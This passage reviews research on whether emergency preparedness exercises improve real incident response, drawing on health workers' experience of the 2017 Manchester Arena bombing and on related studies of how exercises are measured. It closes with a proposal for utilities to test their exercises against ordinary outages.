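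Manchester provided an unusually good opportunity to compare exercises with a real attack. In March 2017, health staff there held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a practical exercise called Socrates, in which they handled 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting. Less than two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them to the Arena bombing.

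The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. But the two groups rated their own performance about the same, at 4.06 and 3.94. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Some had attended both, but the results suggest that practising a response helped more than discussing it.

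Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The interviews contain specific examples, such as managers choosing a new plan for distributing casualties because the Socrates exercise had shown that it could work. But staff rated their own performance, and they weren't randomly assigned to the exercises. The similar performance ratings don't show that the exercises were useless, since staff who had missed them said they benefited from working with colleagues who had attended.

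Other studies are also encouraging but limited. In *Prehospital major incident management* (Hugelius, Edelbring and Blomberg, 2021), 15 Swedish incident commanders said their preparation matched real events well in terms of their knowledge of procedures. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) linked frequent exercises with better preparedness, though well-run organisations may hold more exercises anyway. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had exercised together said it improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for finding important gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them.

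Exercise measurements are often weak. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) found little research on how data from simulated emergencies support the conclusions people draw from them. A later review, *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, still found too little research to say whether the usual assessment methods work. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since most of the tabletop exercises covered by *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) did not systematically collect data on what participants learned.

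Utilities could check their exercises against ordinary outages, since storms and equipment faults interrupt service far more often than major cyberattacks do and many of the same people respond. A group of utilities could record how long each takes during an exercise to notice a fault, send a crew and restore service, then compare those times with its next 20 outages. If the utilities that were fastest in the exercise were also fastest in the outages, exercise times would be a reasonable guide to recovery. They would be a weaker guide to spotting an intruder, because ordinary outages don't test whether operators notice false readings on their screens.
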